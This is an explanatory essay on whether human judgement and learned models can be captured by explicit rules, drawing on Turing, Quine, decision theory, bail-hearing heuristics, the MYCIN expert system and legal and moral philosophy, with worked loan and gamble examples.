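# Whether human decisions can be explained by hard rules, and how far rules can explain learned models

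## What it means to explain a decision by a rule

To explain a decision by a rule is to show that it follows from a general instruction and the facts of the case. For example, a clerk refuses a loan because the bank does not lend to anyone whose debts exceed a certain sum, and this applicant's debts exceed it. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of human judgement has this form, and about whether a patient enough observer could write all the rules down. The disagreement now extends to programs that learn from examples, which can refuse a loan even though nobody wrote an instruction for refusing it.

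### Hard rules and rules of thumb

A hard rule is an exact instruction that fixes one answer for every case it covers and leaves nothing to judgement. Column addition is a clear example. To add 34957 and 70764, a person writes one number under the other and starts at the right. Seven and four make eleven, so they write 1 and carry 1. Five, six and the carried 1 make twelve, so they write 2 and carry 1. Nine, seven and the carried 1 make seventeen, so they write 7 and carry 1. The last two columns give 5 and 10, so the sum is 105721. The person adding never has a choice to make, so two people who follow the procedure correctly will get the same sum. Computer programs work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that a human being can work through one by hand without any insight, intuition or ingenuity.

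Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) uses this sum in a sample dialogue between an interrogator and a hidden respondent. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low because it omits the carry from the tens to the hundreds. Anyone can redo the addition and find the faulty step, which is one attraction of hard rules. The same paper describes the human computer, a person who did calculations for a living, as having "no authority to deviate" from the rules in any detail.

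A person applying a rule of thumb has the authority to set it aside. "Be wary of applicants who have changed jobs twice in a year" is sensible advice to a loan officer, who may ignore it when the applicant is a surgeon moving between hospitals. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, an essay on law, contrasts this with a "serious rule", which dictates what to do in all the cases within its terms. The drawback is that such a rule settles a case even when its purpose would support the opposite decision. If the limit on debt is £40,000, an applicant who owes £41,000 gets no loan, however much she earns. A clerk who approves her loan has either treated the limit as a rule of thumb or started to write a longer rule.

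### One loan, three methods

Suppose a bank looks at two figures only, income and debt, both in thousands of pounds. It could decide by a list of three rules:

1. If debt is above 40, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is 50 or more, lend.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 35 passes line 1, meets line 2 and gets her loan. The complete explanation is that her debt is not above 40 and her income is at least 50.

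The bank could instead multiply income by 0.5 and debt by −1, add the results, and lend if the total is 10 or more. This total is a weighted score, and the multipliers are its weights. The same applicant scores 30 − 35 = −5, so the bank refuses her. No single threshold on income or debt determines the decision. Each extra thousand of debt cancels two thousand of income, so an explanation has to include both figures and this two-to-one ratio.

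A banker could pick those weights by hand, but in a learned model a program finds them. The model's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on examples rather than from rules a person wrote. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, contrasts this with the older practice of programming a response to each set of conditions in advance, and notes that learning helps most where nobody can write a straightforward sequence of if-then rules. Here, each example pairs a past borrower's two figures with the right answer, which is "lend" if the borrower repaid and "refuse" if he defaulted.

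Training begins with arbitrary weights, such as 0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt, with the cutoff held at 10. The first borrower in the records had an income of 60 and a debt of 35, and he defaulted. His score is 30 − 17.5 = 12.5, which is above the cutoff, so the model would have wrongly approved his loan. The training program then changes the weights so that cases like his score lower. One simple method is to subtract a thousandth of his income from the income weight, which falls to 0.44, and a thousandth of his debt from the debt weight, which falls to −0.535. His score becomes 26.4 − 18.725 = 7.675, below the cutoff. When the model wrongly refuses someone who repaid, the program instead adds a thousandth of that person's income and debt to the weights. When the answer is right, it changes nothing. The program does this for each borrower in turn, and after many passes through the records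 the weights stay near values that get most of the past cases right, perhaps 0.5 and −1.

The programmers wrote a hard rule for making corrections, which would run unchanged on tumours or spam. Nobody wrote a rule about loans. Turing argued that a learning machine's basic operating rules stay fixed, while learning changes rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which are valid only for a time. He was answering readers who might find a learning machine paradoxical because they thought a machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, and so should never change. He also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In *Pragmatist Intelligence*, Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) similarly say that a weight survives because it helps the output match the target, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the world.

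A neural network puts further sums between the figures and the answer. Each of these intermediate sums is a hidden unit, which passes on its total if the total is positive and passes on zero if it is not. Suppose training has produced a network with two of them, here with the weights rounded:

- Unit A = income − debt − 10, or zero if that is negative.
- Unit B = 2 × debt − income, or zero if that is negative.
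- Output = A − B − 20. Lend if the output is above zero.

For the applicant with 60 and 35, unit A gives 15 and unit B gives 10. The output is 15 − 10 − 20 = −15, which means a refusal. Training works much as before, except that the program must first calculate, for every weight in every layer, which way a small change would reduce the error. This network has nine adjustable numbers, and large ones have billions. Someone might interpret unit A as spare income and unit B as a measure of over-borrowing, but no one assigned those meanings. One can rewrite a network this small as a short list of exact rules, but that alone does not show how well the method would work on larger networks.

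A trained network is exact arithmetic that always gives the same output for the same input, so in a purely formal sense it is one enormous hard rule. Zerilli calls this tractability and distinguishes it from two more demanding properties. A system is intelligible if an expert can inspect how it works piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. A simple weighted score has all three properties. A long list of rules is tractable and intelligible but too cumbersome to hold in the head, so being made of rules does not guarantee that anyone can follow it. Zerilli classifies both deep networks and human beings as merely tractable. People therefore usually dispute whether loan decisions can be explained by a rule that is short enough to state and uses terms such as income and debt, not whether some exact description of the machinery exists.

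Someone who has to explain the network's refusals might offer the three-line list in place of the network. A simpler model that imitates a more complex one in order to explain it is called a surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. (Zerilli uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness to the way the system computes its answer.)

| Income | Debt | Rule list | Weighted score | Network output |
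|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | lend | −5, refuse | −15, refuse |
| 45 | 5 | refuse | 17.5, lend | 10, lend |
| 80 | 20 | lend | 20, lend | 30, lend |
| 30 | 10 | refuse | 5, refuse | −10, refuse |
| 100 | 38 | lend | 12, lend | 32, lend |
| 50 | 45 | refuse | −20, refuse | −60, refuse |
| 70 | 15 | lend | 20, lend | 25, lend |
| 32 | 4 | refuse | 12, lend | −2, refuse |
| 90 | 30 | lend | 15, lend | 30, lend |
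| 40 | 20 | refuse | 0, refuse | −10, refuse |

The rule list agrees with the network on eight applicants out of ten, a fidelity of 80 per cent, and the weighted score agrees on nine. Both figures depend on who applies. If most applicants resembled those in the top two rows, the rule list's fidelity would be very low.

A rule list can also reach the same decision as a network but give the wrong reason for it. Both turn down the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 45. Under the list, she is refused because her debt is above 40. The network has no such limit. With the same debt and an income of 100, its output would be 25 and she would get the loan. If the bank gave her the list's reason, it would be telling her something false about why it refused her.

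### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing found a similar confusion in what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. He agreed that no one can draw up rules that tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance. A driver stops at red and goes at green, for example, but a faulty signal may show both together. Stopping is perhaps safest, yet it may cause a further difficulty later, which would need its own rule. Turing objected only to the conclusion that people therefore cannot be machines.

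Turing reconstructed the argument as follows. Anyone who ran his life by a complete set of rules of conduct would be a mere machine, but nobody has such a set, so people are not machines. This inference is invalid because something might be a machine without having rules of conduct. It has the same form as "if it is a dog, it is a mammal; it is not a dog; so it is not a mammal."

Turing suspected that the argument was appealing because it confused two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and a person follows them without consulting them. If the argument is about laws of behaviour, its logic is sound, because Turing accepted that being subject to such laws is equivalent to being some sort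 of machine. But the argument then has to assume that no complete set of these laws exists, which is harder to establish than the absence of complete rules of conduct. Someone would have to search for the laws by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances that would justify declaring the search finished.

He backed this up with a program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Simply collecting replies would not be practical, because there are about 10<sup>16</sup> sixteen-figure numbers. An observer who gathered a reply every two seconds for a thousand years would have fewer than two for every million possible questions. Predicting the rest would require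 finding the pattern, and Turing claimed that nobody would.

Turing left few clues to how the program worked. Proudfoot and Copeland (2019), in *Turing's Mystery Machine*, suggest that it simulated a type of cipher device and may have been connected with his post-war work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If they are right, the program was an unusually hard case, because ciphers are designed to hide their pattern from anyone who sees only the output. Patterns in human conduct may be far easier to find. But Turing needed only one example of behaviour that follows a complete and quite short law which observers cannot recover, and a cipher would provide one.

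The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* extends the criticism by arguing that the informality argument shifts from what a person ought to do to what a machine will do. The contrast between people and machines fades when the same question is asked of both. If the world is deterministic, there are rules for what each will do, though perhaps nobody can write them down. If it is not, there need not be such rules for either, since a machine can also draw on chance events. The argument also gives no reason to think that norms for what machines ought to do are any easier to write out than norms for people.

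### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) drew a related distinction between rules that fit behavior and rules that guide it. In his example, two grammars of English have different rules but pick out exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, though on Quine's account neither guides them.

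Quine distinguishes between behavior that fits a rule, which the rule truly describes, and behavior guided by a rule, which the rule helps cause. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Bikić and Mukherjee give the example of a visitor who walks silently through a cemetery. An observer supposes he is following a rule of reverence, but he is silent because he has a sore throat, and he has never heard of the rule. His silence fits the rule, but the rule played no part in causing it.

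For Quine, a rule guides a person's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. This condition is too narrow for machines, and perhaps for people. A pocket calculator runs the rule for carrying but cannot state it, and the rule plainly affects the digits on the display. In a wider sense, a rule guides behaviour if it helps produce it, even if no one can state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that unconscious rules guide native speakers in roughly this way. Quine found the idea obscure without a test to show which of two equivalent grammars was guiding the speaker. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, but argues that he did not.

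The loan list shows what such a test could look like. The list can be rewritten to check income first: refuse if income is below 50; otherwise refuse if debt is above 40; otherwise lend. Both versions give the same decision for every possible applicant, so no record of decisions could show which one a clerk was using. But if a form gives an income of 30 and leaves the debt blank, a clerk who checks income first refuses at once, while one who checks debt first asks for the missing figure. Quine allowed for this kind of evidence, which comes from what people are disposed to do beyond the outputs that the rival rules share. Saul Kripke's sceptical argument that nothing in a person's past settles which rule he was following puts even this evidence in doubt.

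Three views of human decision-making differ on whether rules fit people's decisions and whether rules guide them. The first is that people decide by rules, which guide them whether or not they notice, and which someone could in principle write down in full. The second is that no finite list of rules even fits good judgement, because eventually a case arises for which the list gives a bad answer or none. The third is that decisions follow regularities, as the replies of Turing's program did, but neither the person deciding nor an observer can state those regularities.

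## The view that people decide by rules that can be written down

People who think that human decisions follow rules expect to find a short procedure that works out what a person will do from what she believes and wants. The procedure would not need to list every situation she might meet, just as the procedure for column addition covers every possible sum in a few lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard thinking is that beliefs and desires completely determine what someone does on any given occasion, although some dispute this. If that is right, a decision that breaks the best available rule is a reason to look for a better rule.

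### Expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed the most influential rule of this kind in the 1940s. It covers choices between gambles, which are options whose outcomes have known chances. They began with conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
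- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with A as one of its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

The axioms do not mention money, happiness or any other goal, and their defenders think any sensible person would accept them. Someone who breaks transitivity, for example, can lose money. Suppose she will swap a holiday in Amsterdam for one in Bangkok, and Bangkok for Cardiff, but will then pay £10 to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. After three trades she has the holiday she started with and £10 less, and repeating the trades would cost her another £10. The rationale for independence, as Demski explains on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, is that replacing one prize in a gamble with another that she likes at least as much should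 never make the gamble worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were using a single formula. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), a number for how much she values it. To score a gamble, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability p and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The total is the gamble's expected utility, and she picks the gamble with the highest one.

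The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a choice of holidays to show how to derive utilities from preferences. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An observer offers her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varies the odds until she likes the lottery as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If Amsterdam's utility is set to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, and she reaches this point when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

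Now suppose she has to choose between two new tickets. One gives a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The other gives a 60 per cent chance of Bangkok and otherwise Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. She should take the first ticket. Her ranking and one point of indifference are enough to determine her choice between any two gambles among the three cities, unless their expected utilities are equal.

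### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that many people make in a way the formula cannot reproduce. Both choices involve a draw from 100 numbered tickets. A person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
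| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

In the first pair of options, A gives a certain one million, and choosing B means giving up that certainty for a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people choose A. In the second pair, C gives an 11 per cent chance of one million and D gives a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many of the same people choose D, because the odds feel much the same and the prize is far bigger.

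Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of one and five million dollars, and set the utility of nothing at 0. On the formula, choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), and therefore 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

No utilities satisfy both lines, however cautious the person is or however little use she has for a fifth million. Within each pair in the table, tickets 12 to 100 (the last column) pay the same whichever option she picks, so independence requires her to ignore them. Without that column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

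Financial professionals give these answers too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems. The prizes depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day's close. In the first problem, 68 per cent chose a sure $25,000 over a gamble that could pay $75,000. The second problem removed a $25,000 prize that both options shared, and 77 per cent chose the bet on $75,000. Fifty-three per cent gave both answers and so broke independence. Of 98 Stanford students who chose between bets on a football match, 46 per cent did the same, although a tenth of the group played one of their choices for real money.

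One can keep expected utility as a standard for how people ought to choose and treat the Allais answers as mistakes, but this does not provide a rule for how people actually choose.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, kept the idea of a formula and changed what went into it. A person values gains and losses measured from some reference point, usually her present position, rather than her total wealth. She also multiplies these values by decision weights instead of probabilities. In the 1992 version, the value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

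v(x) = x<sup>0.88</sup> for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)<sup>0.88</sup> for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the last. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains, the weighting function is

w(p) = p<sup>0.61</sup> / (p<sup>0.61</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>0.61</sup>)<sup>1/0.61</sup>

and for losses it has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The best prize in a gamble gets the weight w(p), where p is its probability. The next prize gets w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better.

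The weighting curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty, and shallow in between. Raising the chance of a prize from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.009, about a tenth as much. Expected utility theory treats the two changes as equal, so it cannot explain someone who pays heavily for the last percentage point of safety but cares little about a percentage point elsewhere.

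The 1979 paper has its own version of Allais's problem. The first choice is between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500. The formula values 2,400 at 943 and 2,500 at 978, and the relevant weights are w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. The scores are then:

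- 2,400 for certain: 943
- The three-outcome gamble: 0.334 × 978 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 943, or about 870
- A 34 per cent chance of 2,400: 0.339 × 943, or about 320
- A 33 per cent chance of 2,500: 0.334 × 978, or about 327

The sure sum wins the first choice and the larger prize wins the second, which is the Allais pattern.

The same curves also explain how one person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students. The typical student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, well above its average payout of $5, but valued a 95 per cent chance at only $78, well below its average of $95. The pattern reversed for losses. Students would pay about $8 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, but preferred a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $90. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the entire pattern.

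However, the fitted numbers do not predict the common answers to Allais's own choices. With an exponent of 0.88, five million dollars is worth 4.12 times as much as one million. Option B then scores 1.49 and the certain million scores 1, so the formula predicts that people will gamble. It gives the common answers only if five million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as one million. Such a ratio is at least possible, whereas expected utility needs one that is both below and above 1.1.

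A defender can fairly say that nobody should expect numbers estimated from gambles of up to $400 to hold for millions. Tversky and Kahneman also claimed a reasonably good approximation only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and Allais's first choice depends on the difference between 99 and 100 per cent. But a rule that needs new numbers for each range of stakes is not yet fully written down.

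The theory has a larger gap at the start, because its formula applies only after a person has framed the options, which includes settling what counts as a gain or a loss. The same £500 bonus is a gain to an employee who expected nothing and a loss to one who expected £1,000. Tversky and Kahneman thought psychologists had learned a fair amount about how people frame options, but they conceded that "no formal theory of framing is available".

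### Short rules in a fixed order

Taken literally, prospect theory implies that people raise fractions to fractional powers when they choose an insurance policy. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have proposed that people use much shorter rules. A person checks one fact at a time in a fixed order and stops at the first fact that settles the decision. Such rules are called lexical, or lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by the first letter that differs. A fast-and-frugal tree is a rule of this type for sorting cases into classes. It consists of a few questions, and at least one answer to each ends the process.

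Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data*, describe a tree based on Dhami's observations of several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. The law tells English magistrates to consider the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's character, community ties and bail record, the strength of the prosecution case and anything else that seems relevant. It does not tell them how to combine all this. The tree uses three facts:

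1. Did the prosecution agree to bail? If not, oppose bail.
2. Did the police impose conditions on bail? If so, oppose bail.
3. Did a previous court impose conditions on bail? If so, oppose bail. Otherwise, grant it.

Suppose a defendant has a steady job, a family nearby and no previous convictions, but the prosecution opposes bail. The tree reaches a decision at line 1, so her good record has no effect. Another defendant has a worse record and faces a more serious charge, but the prosecution agrees to bail and neither the police nor any earlier court has imposed conditions. He passes all three lines and goes free until his trial. A weighted score could have allowed the first defendant's advantages to make up for the prosecution's opposition, which is impossible in the tree. Dhami found that rules of this kind matched decisions they had not been fitted to more often than weighted sums of 25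 features did.

Katsikopoulos and Canellas take from Gigerenzer an explanation of why magistrates would decide this way. If a magistrate grants bail and the defendant commits a crime or fails to appear, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody will know if she refuses bail to someone who would have behaved well. Following the prosecution, the police and earlier courts protects her from the only error that could embarrass her. The magistrates themselves claimed to follow due process and review the evidence thoroughly.

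### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried the more direct method of asking experts for their rules and writing programs, called expert systems, to apply them. Unlike a fast-and-frugal tree, which uses a few key facts, an expert system was supposed to hold as much of a specialist's knowledge as its builders could collect.

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built one of the best-known examples, MYCIN, which advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules. One of them, in ordinary English, was:

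*If* the organism's Gram stain is negative, *and* it has the shape of a rod, *and* it grows without oxygen, *then* there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

The Gram stain is a laboratory dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, an expert's rating of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, the program looked for rules that ended in an identity, found this one among others, and checked its conditions in turn. If it lacked a fact, it looked for another rule that could supply it or asked the doctor. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain and the lack of oxygen but enters the rod shape with a certainty of only 0.8. The rule still applies, and the program multiplies the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, by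 the rule's 0.6 to give *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.48.

Another rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.7, based on where the culture came from and how the infection had probably entered the body. If its conditions hold for certain, it closes 70 per cent of the gap between 0.48 and 1, which brings the total to 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.844. At any point the doctor could type "WHY", and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. The displayed rule was a true explanation of the program's behaviour because it produced that behaviour.

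In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice. They took ten cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, five from members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, two from less senior doctors and one from a medical student, and the last was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing which a computer had written. They judged MYCIN's advice acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings. The figures for the five faculty members ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent, and the student scored 30 per cent.

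Each percentage is based on 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best of the faculty by two ratings, too few to show that it was better. The result is still good evidence that written rules can match specialists within a narrow field. The specialists also often disagreed with each other. The raters rejected more than a third of the prescriptions from even the best doctor on the faculty, so there was no single expert judgement for the rules to capture.

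Edward Feigenbaum, another Stanford computer scientist, identified the acquisition of knowledge as the bottleneck in building such systems. An engineer would interview an expert, turn the answers into rules, run them on old cases and show the expert the results, some of which the expert would object to. A doctor might recommend tetracycline for a certain infection, for example, and only remember that the drug can stain growing teeth after seeing the program prescribe it for a six-year-old. The engineer would then add a condition about age, as MYCIN's builders did, and repeat the process. Each new rule could also change the results of earlier ones, so the engineer had more to check as the list grew.

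Asking people for their rules can also fail because people may be wrong about how they decide, as the bail hearings suggest. An engineer who interviewed those magistrates would have written down rules about character, community ties and the strength of the evidence. If Dhami's tree is correct, an expert system built from those rules would have been a poor guide to the magistrates' decisions, even though it accurately recorded how they believed they decided.

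Feigenbaum assumed that experts have rules and that the difficulty is getting experts to state them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that interviewers kept failing because experts no longer decide by rules.

### Predicting choices and explaining them

People who hold this view often claim both that rules fit people's decisions and that rules guide how people decide. An insurer who wants to know how many customers will pay for extra cover needs only the first claim to be true. If prospect theory predicts the right number, the insurer doesn't need to know how the customers decided.

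Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a person with orderly preferences chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never multiplies anything by a probability. How much more we can learn about her from the formula depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as a record of what people choose or are disposed to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, since a person who must choose will always choose something. On that reading, "she took the first ticket because she preferred it" adds little to "she took the first ticket". Most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On this view, the formula is a claim about her mind, but completeness becomes doubtful, because she may have no settled judgement about two very different options.

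Supporters of fast-and-frugal trees make a stronger claim, that rules guide people's decisions. Katsikopoulos and Canellas argue that describing a decision formally does not explain how it came about, and that an explanation has to give the order in which a person takes in information and combines it. A good match with past decisions is not enough to show that rules guide people. Reordering the lines of the bail tree, like reordering those of the bank's loan list, would not change any outcome, and a magistrate who weighed all three facts at once and required a perfect score would make the same decisions. A record of which papers magistrates read, and where they stop reading, would help show whether they follow the tree.

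## The view that no list of rules captures judgement

Some people think that no list of rules can capture judgement, because every list will eventually give a bad answer or none, however often people amend it. They don't think judgement is arbitrary, since good judges, kind friends and strong chess players get things right again and again. But they think these people do so without a complete set of instructions, conscious or unconscious.

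### A ban on vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is much less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

Hart argued that lawmakers have to use general words, and that people can communicate with such words only if some standard instances are beyond doubt, as a car is for "vehicle". But inventors and nature keep producing things that share only some features with the standard instance, such as roller skates. Neither the word nor the facts settle whether roller skates are vehicles, so someone has to decide. A judge can deduce what follows if they are, but not whether they are. Hart thought the decision could still be rational if the judge made it by reference to social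 aims.

Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later used the term "open texture". Zeifert explains in *Rethinking Hart* that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced this term in 1945 for a feature of most empirical concepts.

A judge can turn a ban on vehicles into a hard rule by defining "vehicle", but the ban itself doesn't determine which definition to use. Hart described a judge who picks out three features of a car: it normally travels on land, it can carry a person and it propels itself. If the judge treats these as the test of a vehicle, he must keep out a child's electric car and let in bicycles.

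A definition can also have doubtful cases of its own. In 1931 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines applied to an aeroplane. Congress had defined "motor vehicle" to include "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but the Court held that the law did not cover it, because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land.

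Hart drew a moderate conclusion from such cases. "Even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines," he wrote, and he thought a court that treated every case as doubtful would have no rules at all. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he considered open texture an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its makers could not have foreseen.

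The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with an example that challenges the core cases as well. In Schauer's account in the *New York University Law Review*, a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, so the ban seems to forbid the memorial, though hardly anyone would want it to. A council could handle both examples by adding "except memorials and roller skates". To show that no list is good enough, one has to show that the need for such amendments never ends.

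### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979) argues for this conclusion about morality in *Virtue and Reason*. He begins with a kind person, who reliably behaves kindly when a situation calls for it. She does so because she sees that the situation calls for kindness, not out of blind habit, and McDowell regards this reliable sensitivity as a form of knowledge.

McDowell thinks nobody could write down what she knows as a general principle. If someone could, the principle would serve as a major premise, and her decision would follow from it and a minor premise about the facts, as the bank's refusal follows from its limit on debt and the applicant's figures. In his view, however subtle the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to its own author. The author need not have changed her mind, because the code had never fully expressed what she thought. McDowell takes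 this from Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

McDowell offers little direct proof that the exceptions never end. He says it should be obvious "to an unprejudiced eye", and spends much of the paper on the prejudice that a person can act consistently only by following a principle that can be stated. He uses Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil who learns to add 2 to argue that even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. If so, moral judgement can also depend on such a sense and still be consistent.

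This removes one reason for insisting that morality must have a formula. It does not show that morality lacks one, because adding 2 rests on the same shared sense but has a formula. The claim that no moral code can settle every case still depends on the examples.

McDowell also has to explain how someone could make a reasoned decision without the missing premise. Suppose a woman misses a party to comfort a friend. She does so because she cares about her friends and knows that this one is in trouble. But she may also have promised the host that she would come, and her reasons for comforting her friend do not explain why that concern prevailed. A ranking of concerns would explain this if anyone could draw it up in advance for every predicament. McDowell instead proposes that she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact, and that others can understand her if they can come to see the situation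 the same way.

He gives a similar account of courage. When her duty requires her to face danger, a courageous person sees the danger as no reason at all to run away, rather than as a reason that her duty outweighs. In other situations, she would see danger as a reason to run. The bank's weighted score cannot treat debt this way, because each extra thousand always lowers the total by the same amount.

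One objection is that McDowell makes virtue hard to codify by defining each virtue so broadly. On his account, a kind person must also recognise when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so nobody can fully possess one virtue without possessing them all. Codifying kindness would therefore mean codifying all of morality. A critic could instead define kindness in one line, as giving some weight to other people's feelings. That definition does not specify how much weight to give, or what to do when feelings and rights conflict, so the critic would still need a rule for combining the virtues.

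### Reasons that change their force

Such a rule could be a long weighted score, with a plus for truthfulness, a minus for causing pain, and so on. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy claims that a change of context can reverse the practical force of any consideration, so a plus can become a minus. Telling the truth is generally good, for example, but not when a Gestapo agent is asking, even if he only asks the time.

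Dancy's position is called moral particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes its strongest defensible version as the view that moral thought can be rational without a suitable supply of principles, which are "at best crutches". According to Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006), Dancy still thinks a principle can remind someone how important a feature can be, but the final judgement should rest on the case in front of her.

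A verdict can change without any change in a reason's force. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, and finally learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. A weighted score could produce all three verdicts while counting the broken promise against the action every time. To show that a reason's force itself changes, Dancy needs cases like the Gestapo one, where truthfulness seems to count for nothing or even against the action.

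Even if Dancy is right about those cases, morality could still have rules. Consider a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Pressing the top switch turns the light on or off depending on the position of the bottom one, so its effect reverses with the context. Yet, with suitable wiring, a single rule covers every case: the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone can therefore accept everything Dancy says about reasons and still expect to find a complete set of moral principles.

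### Patterns that people can learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right actions must share a pattern that moral principles could state without using moral words. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new actions, often in ways that other speakers accept. If right actions shared no such pattern, the examples would give a learner no guidance about new cases.

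The opposing claim is that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the actions a moral word covers share no natural feature. Tsu (2012) reports in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this claim violates a platitude about language, roughly that a word cannot apply to one thing and not another unless the two differ in some way. Tsu offers a limited defence of shapelessness against them.

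McDowell had already discussed how pupils learn to get new cases right after a teacher shows them what to do in a few instances and says something about why. He agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be even more remarkable if they had to guess a universal formula from so little evidence. On his account, teaching changes which similarities a pupil notices, and this works because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life.

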